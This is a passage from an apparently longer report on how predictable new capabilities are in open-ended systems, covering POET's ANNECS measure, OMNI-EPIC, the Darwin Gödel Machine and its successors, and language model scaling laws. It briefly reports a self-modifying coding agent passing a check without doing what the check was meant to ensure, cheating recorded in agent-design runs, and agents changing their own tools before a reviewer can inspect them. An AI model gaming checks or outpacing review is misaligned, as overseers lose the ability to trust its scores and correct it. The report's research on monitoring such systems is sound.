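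This makes every question about such a system decidable, though often only in theory. A row of 100 cells has about $10^{30}$ states, so waiting for it to repeat is impractical. Adams and colleagues also argue that a finite system can keep producing novelty beyond this limit only if something outside it affects it. When they let the rules change over time, open-ended behaviour appeared most reliably if the changes depended partly on the system's own state, and only that version kept producing it as the systems became larger. Anyone forecasting a system of this kind would have to model its environment too.

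For warnings, a more important limitation of the undecidability proofs is that they concern what will ever happen, while a forecaster usually wants to know what will happen by some date. A forecaster with a perfect model of a deterministic system and its present state can run the model for 1,000 steps and see whether a particular trait appears by then. But if the model runs no faster than the system, the result gives no advance warning.

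Like Day's theorem, these results can apply to both classes and single outcomes, but they rule out only a method that is guaranteed to be correct in every case. Someone can still use past cases to estimate that a class of inventions has a 90 per cent chance of appearing within ten years.

### Unpredictable to whom?

Some of the unpredictability in these cases depends on what the observer knows, which is why Hughes and colleagues included an observer in their definition. Taylor (2019), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes exploratory, expansive and transformational open-endedness by how each relates to the space of possible behaviours, so the choice of space matters. If an observer leaves out a relevant variable, an innovation that depends on it may seem to come from outside the space, while someone who included the variable may see the same innovation as another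 point within the space.

Observers can differ greatly in how well placed they are to anticipate an invention such as PCR. Before the method was published, its inventor, Kary Mullis, and his colleagues at the biotechnology company Cetus already knew how it worked, while an analyst counting citations had no sign of it. A specialist outside the company would have known more than the analyst but less than the Cetus team. According to Youn and colleagues, PCR depended on precise control of heating and cooling and on the ability to isolate short pieces of DNA, so someone who understood both had a better chance of anticipating it than someone choosing from billions of pairs of codes.

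Independent inventions provide some evidence about what informed observers could foresee. *Not by transmission alone* notes that people may invent the same thing several times, at different times or places, and suggests that the frequency of reinvention may indicate how easy it is to invent. If several groups reach the same idea without copying one another, the idea was probably within reach of people with their knowledge. In that case, stopping one inventor of a dangerous technology might delay it only briefly.

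More knowledge can't make specific inventions completely predictable, because a forecast that described PCR in full detail would itself have been the invention of PCR. Forecasting a class of inventions avoids this difficulty. A biologist in 1980 could have predicted that someone would find a fast way to copy DNA, and considered its possible uses, without knowing how the method would work.

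## POET and its count of novel environments created and solved

The designers of POET wrote the code that defines every terrain the program can produce, so they were better placed to list its possible products than anyone in 1980 was to list future inventions. Wang, Lehman and colleagues described the original version in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). In *Enhanced POET* (2020), they described a successor and introduced the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS), which they used to measure both versions. The ANNECS curves for the two versions started out alike but ended very differently.

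### How the loop works

Each agent is a simulated two-legged robot that must cross a terrain from left to right. A small neural network controls its hip and knee motors, using 24 inputs that include ten rangefinder readings. The robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a terrain as solved if an agent reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

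In the original POET, five properties describe a terrain: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and its roughness. The program starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats the following procedure.

1. It mutates terrains. If an agent scores at least 200 on its terrain, that terrain may have offspring. The program copies it and randomly changes some of its properties, for example by making the widest gap 0.4 units wider. It creates up to 512 candidates at a time.
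2. It applies the minimal criterion. A copy of the parent terrain's agent tries each candidate, and the program keeps only the candidates on which it scores between 50 and 300. Lower scores mean that the terrain is too hard for now, and higher scores that it is too easy.
3. It picks the most novel candidates. A terrain's novelty is its average distance from the five most similar terrains, past or present. Before admitting a candidate, the program looks for the best agent for it in the whole population and checks the minimal criterion again. When the population is full, the oldest terrains retire to an archive.
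4. It trains every agent on its own terrain. The training method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's network and shifts the network towards the copies that scored best.
5. It transfers agents. The program tests each agent on the other terrains, both as it is and after one step of training there. An agent that beats the current occupant replaces it with a copy of itself.

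Training happens in every iteration, and the other steps happen less often. Enhanced POET creates terrains every 150 iterations and attempts transfers every 25.

An earlier program by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley accepted a new maze only if one of its current agents could solve it. POET also accepts terrains that no agent has solved yet, if they look learnable. Its population may therefore include unsolved terrains at any moment.

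### Novelty by ranking, terrain by neural network

The original POET compares terrains by their listed properties, which someone has to choose beforehand. Enhanced POET compares them by how the agents rank on each one. It tests all current and archived agents on each terrain, treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, and converts the agents' ranks into numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two terrains is the Euclidean distance between their lists of numbers.

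Suppose three agents come first, second and third on flat ground, which gives the list (0.5, 0, −0.5). If they finish in the same order on gentle bumps, the distance between the two terrains is zero, however different they look. Now suppose the agent in last place walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but lets it clear tall stumps. If the order reverses on terrain with such stumps, the list becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and the distance from flat ground is √2 (about 1.41).

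The ranking method requires no knowledge of walking or terrain, so researchers could apply it in almost any domain. However, it fails to detect novelty in a new feature that helps or harms every agent equally, because such a feature leaves the ranking unchanged.

Enhanced POET also differs in drawing its terrain with a small neural network, which takes a horizontal position as input and gives the height of the ground there. The first networks have no hidden nodes and tend to draw flat or sloping ground. Mutations then add nodes and connections, and the ground becomes more intricate. In principle, these networks can draw any landscape at any level of detail.

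The successor is also stricter about transfers. An incoming agent must beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after the incoming agent takes a training step.

### What ANNECS counts

ANNECS stands for "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved". An environment counts if it meets two conditions:

- When the program creates it, it passes the minimal criterion against all the agents of the run so far, including archived ones.
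- The program eventually solves it.

As a formula,

$$\text{ANNECS}(t)=\sum_i m_i\,s_i(t),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if environment $i$ passed the minimal criterion when it was created and 0 otherwise, and $s_i(t)$ is 1 if some agent has solved it by iteration $t$. Wang and colleagues reason that a system whose existing agents can already solve everything it will go on to create has stopped producing meaningful challenges, and that a system deserves no credit for impossible ones.

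Take five new terrains, with the original bounds of 50 and 300, and let the best agent's score decide whether a terrain passes:

| Terrain | Best current agent | Best archived agent | Best score after training | Added to ANNECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | not trained | 0 (too hard) |
| B | 140 | 320 | 260 | 0 (too easy for an archived agent) |
| C | 120 | 90 | 240 | 1 |
| D | 90 | 60 | 180 | 0 (never solved) |
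| E | 60 | 55 | 235 | 1 |

Terrain B is a reasonable challenge for the current agents, so the program may train one on it, but it is already too easy for an archived agent. Terrain D meets the first condition but not the second. ANNECS therefore rises by 2, with terrains C and E each adding 1, even if the agent on C learned to step over a slightly higher bump and the agent on E learned to survive a long drop.

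### The plateau and the slowdown

Wang and colleagues compared five runs of each version, using 60,000 iterations and 40 active terrains. A run of that length took Enhanced POET about 12 days on 750 processor cores. At first the two versions had similar counts. The original's count then slowed and reached a plateau after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's count kept growing almost linearly, though a little more slowly after 30,000.

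Extrapolating the early curves would have produced much the same forecast for both versions, and it would have been badly wrong for the original. A forecaster who had read the original's code could have done better. In 2019 Wang and colleagues warned that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty. In that encoding, 23 upward mutations are enough to take the tallest stump or the widest gap from its starting size to the maximum. The robot's body is also fixed, so beyond some width it cannot jump a gap however well it is trained. These facts were a good reason to expect a plateau, but predicting that it would come at around 20,000 iterations also required knowing how quickly the agents would work through the available terrains.

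Enhanced POET differs from the original in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't by itself prove that the terrain encoding caused the difference. But Wang and colleagues also tested two of the other changes separately on the old kind of terrain. POET reached the same diversity and difficulty as before in both tests, using 82 per cent more computation with the new novelty measure and about 20 per cent less with the stricter transfer rule. Neither change seems to have extended the range of terrains POET could produce with the old encoding, so the new encoding is the most likely cause.

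The Enhanced POET paper attributes the slowdown after 30,000 iterations to the difficulty of the later terrains. Agents need more training before they score well enough for their terrains to have offspring. The paper does not include the data behind this explanation. It also predicts that the curve for Enhanced POET will eventually flatten, once there are no new terrains that the robot could physically cross.

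The size of the agents' networks may also limit ANNECS. In Enhanced POET, every agent has two hidden layers of 40 nodes, however hard its terrain. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) let the networks add nodes and connections as they evolved. ANNECS grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations when the networks had a fixed size, but kept growing at a steady rate with the best version of the growing networks. Fixed networks with only 20 nodes in each layer solved fewer than 80 terrains in a whole run.

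This evidence is thin because computing costs limited Nasir and colleagues to two runs of each version. They also used 20 active terrains instead of 40, so their figure of 13,000 iterations is not comparable with the earlier 30,000. The growing networks took about three times as long to run, so their advantage would look smaller on a graph of ANNECS against computing time.

Still, the result makes a slowing curve harder to interpret. Growth may slow because the terrains are running out, the agents are too small, or each new challenge takes longer. If the agents' size is the limit, a developer would be wrong to stop worrying when the count goes flat, because a larger network could restart the growth.

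### Gaits and landings

The agents in Enhanced POET learned to cross jagged ground, to walk quickly and efficiently on flat ground with alternating steps, and to brace for landing after a long fall. None of these skills appears in the scoring rule. Someone who had read the rule could have made a class-level forecast that the agents would get better at crossing obstacles. To predict the braced landings, they would also have had to guess that the program would generate terrain with high drops and then find an agent that could learn to survive them.

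The 2019 paper traces the history of one gait. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of that terrain with small stumps and placed a copy of the agent in it. The copy kept stumbling, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred it back to the flat terrain, where it replaced the crouching agent. Further training there raised its score to 349.

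Training on stumps led to better walking on flat ground, which probably would not have happened without the transfer. With transfers switched off, the crouching agent trained on flat ground for 3,000 iterations, kept crouching, and scored 309.

### Direct training and a hand-made curriculum

In 2019 Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could produce the same skills. They took five difficult terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents from scratch on each one, using POET's training method and making five attempts per terrain. The best scores on the five terrains ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solved. On the terrain with wide gaps, one agent lowered a foot into the first gap and balanced there until time ran out, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling and lost it almost no points.

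The 2020 experiment was larger. From each of five runs of Enhanced POET, the researchers chose one terrain solved early, one around the middle and one late, each time taking the terrain with the lowest initial score. They then tried to solve these 15 terrains by direct training from scratch and, separately, with a hand-made curriculum that began with a completely flat version of the terrain and raised the ground towards its full height in steps of 2 per cent. They used each method with both evolution strategies and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and made 300 attempts altogether. Each attempt had as much simulated time as POET had spent on the terrain and its ancestors.

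Both approaches could solve early terrains, but they did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. According to Wang and colleagues, neither algorithm could solve any late terrain on its own, although evolution strategies had solved all of them inside POET. The training method was therefore good enough, but the agents lacked a suitable series of earlier challenges.

The comparison favours POET because every target was a terrain it had already solved. POET may never reach a target named in advance, as the 2019 paper acknowledges. Gradually raising the ground is also only one possible curriculum, so a different one might have worked.

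Better evidence comes from three runs of the original POET in which the researchers disabled only transfers. These runs solved none of the terrains classed as extremely challenging, which combine tall stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. Transfers are clearly important, though there were fewer stepping stones than transfers. In the original runs, about half of some 19,000 replacement attempts succeeded. The stricter rule later cut the success rate to 22 per cent without making the results worse, so many of the earlier replacements were probably due to noise in the scores.

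In *LLM-POET*, Aki, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) used this kind of control as a measure. They ran POET with soft-bodied robots and used a language model to design the terrains. For each terrain, they compared the score of POET's agent with the best score of an agent trained on that terrain alone. The average benefit was 1.11 points with the language model and 0.83 when an Enhanced POET network generated the terrains. The first figure is 34 per cent higher, but each average has an uncertainty of 0.42, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two versions produced 97 and 95 terrains, so counting terrains would not have distinguished them.

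### The stepping-stone argument

Stanley and Joel Lehman, two of POET's designers, argued in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that ambitious achievements usually depend on earlier discoveries that do not resemble them. A search that rewards only resemblance to the goal will discard those discoveries. Since nobody can tell beforehand which discoveries will matter, Stanley and Lehman think it is better to collect many different ones and see where they lead. Their examples include the microwave oven, which came from radar research, and the computer, which depended on vacuum tubes rather than improvements to the abacus.

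Historical examples like these are easy to find in hindsight, and they don't show how often a planned search succeeds. The POET experiments are more informative because the researchers could rerun the search without transfers or with a planned route. The results support the argument, but only for one robot crossing obstacles.

If the argument is right, someone who watches only for discoveries that resemble a feared skill can miss the ones that lead to it. Nobody studying the stumps at iteration 400 would have expected them to change how an agent walked on flat ground. Still, a guess that a transfer will come from a closely related terrain is better than most. In one round of transfers that Wang and colleagues mapped, most of the successful ones were between such terrains, and only a few agents came from distant branches of the family tree.

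POET tests agents on one another's terrains to see which skills transfer, rather than predicting this in advance. A developer who feared a particular skill could do something similar, but only if they had thought of the skill beforehand. They would keep a terrain that requires the skill outside the program and regularly test every agent on it. A rising score would reveal partial progress, whatever its source, much as regular tests for growth on citrate could have done in Lenski's experiment.

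### ANNECS as a warning

ANNECS counts an environment only after an agent solves it, so by the time the count rises, an agent already has the skill. In the original POET, extremely challenging terrains took an average of 2,178 iterations to go from creation to solution, or about 21 hours at the speed of those runs. Each terrain was in the population throughout that time, so anyone who looked at the list of unsolved terrains could have seen what the agent was learning to cross.

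Some new skills never affect the count. The crouching agent and the standing agent both eventually scored well above 230 on flat ground, so replacing one with the other did not increase the number of solved terrains.

The count can also rise when little of interest is happening. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) gives the example of a program that trains an agent only on mazes. If the agent struggles with each new variation before solving it, measures such as ANNECS keep rising even though the agent is not becoming more capable in general. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) responds to a similar concern by adding a third condition, that a language model must judge the new task interesting.

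The total also does not show how skills are distributed among the agents. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents from one run on its first 80 solved terrains, they found no generalists. Agents mostly did badly on terrains much later than their own and had only limited success on earlier ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes ACCEL, which trains a single agent to handle many different terrains, and reports that its agents rarely solved the most extreme ones from POET. The late agents in the experiments by Nasir and colleagues were more versatile, and those from the best version left only 10 per cent of 60 terrains from other versions unsolved. Of two systems with the same count, one could therefore contain 80 narrow specialists and the other a few agents that can do nearly everything. If a harm required several skills at once, only the second system might be able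 to cause it.

The count is still useful for planning, because its near-linear growth lets a developer estimate how many newly solved terrains there will be to inspect over the next few thousand iterations. Each addition to the count corresponds to a particular terrain and agent that can be examined. Unlike the evolutionary activity statistics, ANNECS counts a discovery without requiring it to have survived for a long time. But someone still has to inspect the terrains, because one that trains a dangerous skill raises the count by the same amount as any other.

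### The case for accepting the uncertainty

Wang and colleagues accept that nobody can know what a run of POET will find, and they expect a sceptic to call it a meandering walk dangerously close to random. They reply that the agents' skills are meaningful, that some exceed what people might have thought possible, and that no other practical method seems able to teach these skills from scratch. They argue that researchers may gain very powerful search processes if they accept algorithms that "will not tell us our destinations ahead of time".

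The control experiments support this reply fairly well, at least against the charge of randomness, but they do not address safety. Accepting surprises is safe in this world because a surprising gait harms nobody. The same policy would need a separate defence in a domain where some discoveries could do damage.

The paper also discusses the prospect of running POET in an unbounded domain, where the count might never level off. Forecasting would be harder there, because the original POET's plateau was foreseeable only from the limits of its terrain, which were visible in the code. Enhanced POET's networks can in theory generate any landscape, so the main limit a forecaster can still inspect in advance is the robot's body, and an unbounded domain would lack that limit too.

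## Open-ended programs built on language models

POET can produce only the terrains that its encoding can represent. A language model can write a new task as computer code, or rewrite the program that tries to solve it, so the range of possible outputs is much wider and harder to inspect in advance. The outputs are easier to read, however, because they are in English and Python.

### Choosing interesting tasks

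In a large enough world, countless tasks, such as arranging the same cutlery in slightly different ways, would pass POET's minimal criterion but teach nothing worthwhile. Researchers have tried to define interestingness with formulas, but programs tend to satisfy these formulas with trivial variations. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge interestingness instead, reasoning that a model trained on human writing has learned what people find interesting.

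OMNI first weights each task by how fast the agent's success rate on it is changing. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the language model then labels the others interesting or boring, and the program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. A test in a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were improving equally on all the interesting and boring tasks, and not at all on the hard ones, the boring tasks would take up about 86 per cent of the training (90/105) without labels and 0.6 per cent with correct labels. OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

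In *OMNI-EPIC*, the model also generates the tasks. The program keeps an archive of tasks that its simulated robots have solved or failed. It picks one at random, retrieves similar ones and gives them to a language model, which describes a new task in English. A model then writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. The program next compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interesting. Otherwise, a robot trains on it, starting from the skills learned on the most similar solved task.

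In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The program then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the program's later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

The researchers measured progress with their adapted version of ANNECS, which leaves out solved tasks that a language model judges uninteresting. In five runs, this count kept rising until the end. It was significantly higher than in versions without the archive or without any judgement of interest. But the runs were short. The one the paper describes in most detail had 16 solved tasks, 6 failures and 1 discarded task, so the count could easily plateau in longer runs, as it did with the original POET.

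The adapted count also depends on automatic judgements that may be wrong. In a study, 50 participants agreed with the program about whether a robot had completed its task only 72.7 per cent of the time. The comparison with the version that ignores interest is partly circular, because the full program selects tasks for the same quality that raises the count.

### Does a judge of interest make tasks easier to predict?

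The kinds of task the program generates may be partly predictable. The researchers ran it for 200 iterations without training any robots, assuming that they would succeed. Many of the tasks fell into a few families: kicking a ball into a goal, delivering objects, crossing platforms or rough ground, and fetching things. Someone asked to invent challenges for a small robot might well have named most of these. An observer with the same model and a copy of the archive could also request a hundred proposals and see which kinds were most common. That would give a forecast of the kinds of task likely to come next, but it would soon go out of date as the archive changed.

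Other evidence suggests the opposite. The researchers mapped each task to a point on a plane, divided the plane into cells and counted the cells the tasks occupied. The full program's tasks filled significantly more cells than those from the version without a judge of how interesting tasks were, so they were more varied. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, yet many later ones had moving platforms, buttons or levers. The researchers searched online and found no copies of the tasks, but they could not rule out that some resembled the model's training data.

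These findings are compatible because the judge may both keep the program within the range of things people consider worth doing and remove the near-copies that would have been easiest to predict. For anyone looking for a warning, it probably matters more that a reviewer can read a task's English description and stop the task before training begins, although the reviewer cannot tell from the description how a robot will learn to solve it.

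### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike OMNI-EPIC, which changes the tasks and keeps the training method the same, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the tasks fixed and has the agent rewrite its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

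The program evolves coding agents. Each agent is a Python program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The agent's Python code changes, but the language model does not. The first agent had a tool for running commands and an editing tool that could only display or overwrite whole files.

1. The program chooses a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
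3. The parent adds this improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children has a weight of $0.5\times0.2=0.10$. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

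Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real issues from Python projects) and Polyglot (programming exercises in six languages). The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on a 50-task sample of Polyglot. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain nearly a third smaller than on the sample. One likely reason is that the program had picked the best of many agents by their scores on the same few tasks, which favours agents that scored well by luck.

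The researchers also tested versions with one feature changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the most difference. Without it, a single bad change made all later improvements harder, and the Polyglot score did not rise. When the first agent made every change, the score improved early and then levelled off, so a forecast extrapolated from the early iterations would have been too high, as with the original POET.

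The full program's final scores in three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so someone who had seen them could probably have forecast a fourth run's score to within a few points.

### The changes behind the score

The researchers did not specify which features the agents should add. In the lineage that produced the best SWE-bench agent, one change made the agent check its answer and try again if the answer was empty or altered only test files, with a limit of three attempts. Another let the editor display a chosen range of lines, and a third let it replace a piece of text that occurred exactly once in the file. The program also produced a change that let an agent attempt a task several times and use another language model to pick the best solution.

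A programmer could have made a good class-level forecast here, because an editor that can only overwrite whole files obviously needs improving. Predicting the effect on the score would have been harder. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same kind of editing tool could lead to very different performance.

The curve of the best score so far can't fall, so it doesn't show setbacks. At iterations 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, the lineage that led to the best final agent produced agents that scored lower than their parents. Someone looking only at the best score would have had no reason to watch that lineage.

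The curve also depends on the language model inside the agent. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the final SWE-bench agent's score from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent. The first agent scored only 19.0 per cent with the newer model, so the added tools raised the score by about 40 points. On Polyglot, the tools that the program had developed with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by only 1.2 points, or about three exercises out of 225. Zhang and colleagues see both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot result is weak support. It also shows how hard it would be to forecast the effect of the same tools with a different model.

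In one experiment, a variant passed a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent's behaviour steadily worse in that respect while its score rises. They report no harmful behaviour, and they ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits. The archive keeps each change, and a SWE-bench run produced only 80 new agents in about two weeks, so a person could realistically have read every change.

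### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coder will also be better at improving itself, since self-modification is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do.

They propose judging an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The quantity they want to know, "clade metaproductivity", is the expected score of the best agent that the clade will eventually contain. Since nobody can observe this during a run, they estimate it from the tests so far:

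$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests that } a \text{ and its descendants passed}}{\text{tests that } a \text{ and its descendants took}}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, while its two children pass 12 and 18 of 60. Its clade has passed 60 of 180, or 33 per cent. Agent B passes 20 of 60, but its children pass 30 and 34, so its clade has passed 84 of 180, or 47 per cent. A rule based on individual scores favours A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses clade scores, favours B.

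Wang and colleagues compared their estimate with the scores that guide two earlier programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as letting the best agent so far make the next change. After each run, they found the highest score among each agent's descendants and calculated how closely each program's guiding score correlated with it. To avoid circularity when testing their own estimate, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant. In the weighted figures, agents count more when their estimates rest on more tests.

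| Program | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

Squaring the weighted correlations gives the share of variation in descendants' best scores that each measure accounts for. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's own score accounts for about 8 per cent of this variation on SWE-bench and 15 per cent on Polyglot. The clade estimate accounts for about 61 per cent on SWE-bench and 39 per cent on Polyglot.

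The clade estimate's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller without weighting. Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlations from a different run for each program, and only after the runs had ended, so the correlations do not show how well the estimate would forecast later scores during a run. Still, an agent's own score was a poor guide on both benchmarks, much as current fitness was misleading in one of Lenski's populations.

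The evidence that the better guide produced better agents is weaker. With 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The gap on Polyglot was equally small. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half as much computing time on SWE-bench, partly because it ran tests and modifications in parallel. In a run with 8,000 tests, it raised an agent's score on the full 500 tasks from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The score also rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used.

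These results suggest that a developer should track individual scores to learn what agents can do now, and clade scores to judge which lineages are likely to improve. Neither score identifies the tools that a lineage will invent. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is at first the same as its own score. The clade score adds information only after the agent has had children and the program has tested them, much as a component in Echo had to survive for some time before it counted as adaptive.

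### Successors in 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this clade-based search but gives the agent more evidence before it changes itself. The agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its failure at one task with another lineage's attempt at the same task. With a small Qwen model, the program raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The score can now rise by less than 7 points, so a flat curve would not show that the program had stopped inventing tools.

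Liu and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model that shows why a score may be easier to forecast than the changes behind it. An agent has $L$ features, of which $d$ are wrong, and each task requires $k$ particular features to be right. The chance of solving a task is then

$$P=\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k.$$

With 100 features and four required per task, an agent with 20 wrong features solves about 41 per cent of tasks, and one with 10 wrong features solves about 66 per cent. The expected score depends only on how many features are wrong, so two agents with entirely different faults can have the same score. However, the model assumes that a perfect agent exists, so it describes a search that eventually ends rather than an open-ended one.

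In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the procedure that proposed improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. The paper reports how performance improved over time and gives examples of what the program invented, including a persistent memory and a way to track performance. Improvement procedures evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also produced better agents for grading mathematics, a task they had not evolved on.

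This work includes a more direct measure of the ability to improve. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the researchers keep the improving part of the program fixed while it generates new agents, choose the best agent on one set of tasks, and score that agent on another. A developer could run this test at intervals, without waiting for a long lineage to develop. It is probably a better aggregate than the score on coding tasks for tracking whether self-improvement is speeding up. So far, the researchers have used only fixed sets of tasks and unchanging language models, and they say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

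Agents cannot yet reliably design other agents, according to *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026). The agents they built rarely matched human designs, and most of the exceptions came from proprietary frontier models. The study also records whether cheating was detected in each run, which is useful because cheating can raise a score.

Some newer systems leave less time for inspection. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. A reviewer could in principle read the code of each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine before its first test, but an agent that changes itself mid-task may start using a new tool before anyone can look at it.

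## Language models with predictable loss and less predictable abilities

The programs in the previous section used already trained language models. Training such a model has one fixed objective, predicting the next piece of text, and doesn't involve inventing tasks or keeping an archive of discoveries, so it isn't an open-ended search. This report includes it because researchers have measured the gap between predictable overall trends and unpredictable specific results more closely in language models than in any of the other systems. They can train models of many sizes by the same recipe, forecast the average error of a larger one, and then test it on hundreds of separate tasks.

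### A scaling law for loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of $-\log p$ over a large body of text, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

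$$L(N,D)=\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}+e.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Developers estimate the five constants by training smaller models. The constant $e$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Suppose, with invented constants, that $\alpha=\beta=0.3$ and $e=1.7$, and that the first two terms are 0.2 and 0.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Each tenfold increase in both model size and data roughly halves both terms, because $10^{-0.3}$ is about one half. It also multiplies the training compute, which is roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, by 100.

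| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.7 = 2.30 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.7 = 2.00 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.05 + 0.1 + 1.7 = 1.85 |

A developer who had fitted the constants to small models could forecast the loss of 1.85 before training the largest model. Adding parameters without data would reduce the loss less. With 10 billion parameters but still 20 billion tokens, the loss would be 2.20.

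Such forecasts have a good record. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that scaling curves for loss had held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.85 means only that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens has risen from about 14 to 16 per cent. The improvement could come from better spelling, arithmetic or knowledge of poisons.

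### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the first full statement of this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that large models improve smoothly on average, while particular skills can appear abruptly.

Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent.

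Both curves have few points. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its accuracy could have risen gradually over that range.

A model can gain a skill suddenly while its loss falls smoothly, because each skill affects only a tiny part of what the model can produce. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.00004. Ganguli and colleagues compare this difference in predictability to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

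Some harmful properties did change smoothly. The toxicity of the models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, rose steadily with size, so someone who had measured it in small models could probably have forecast it for larger ones.

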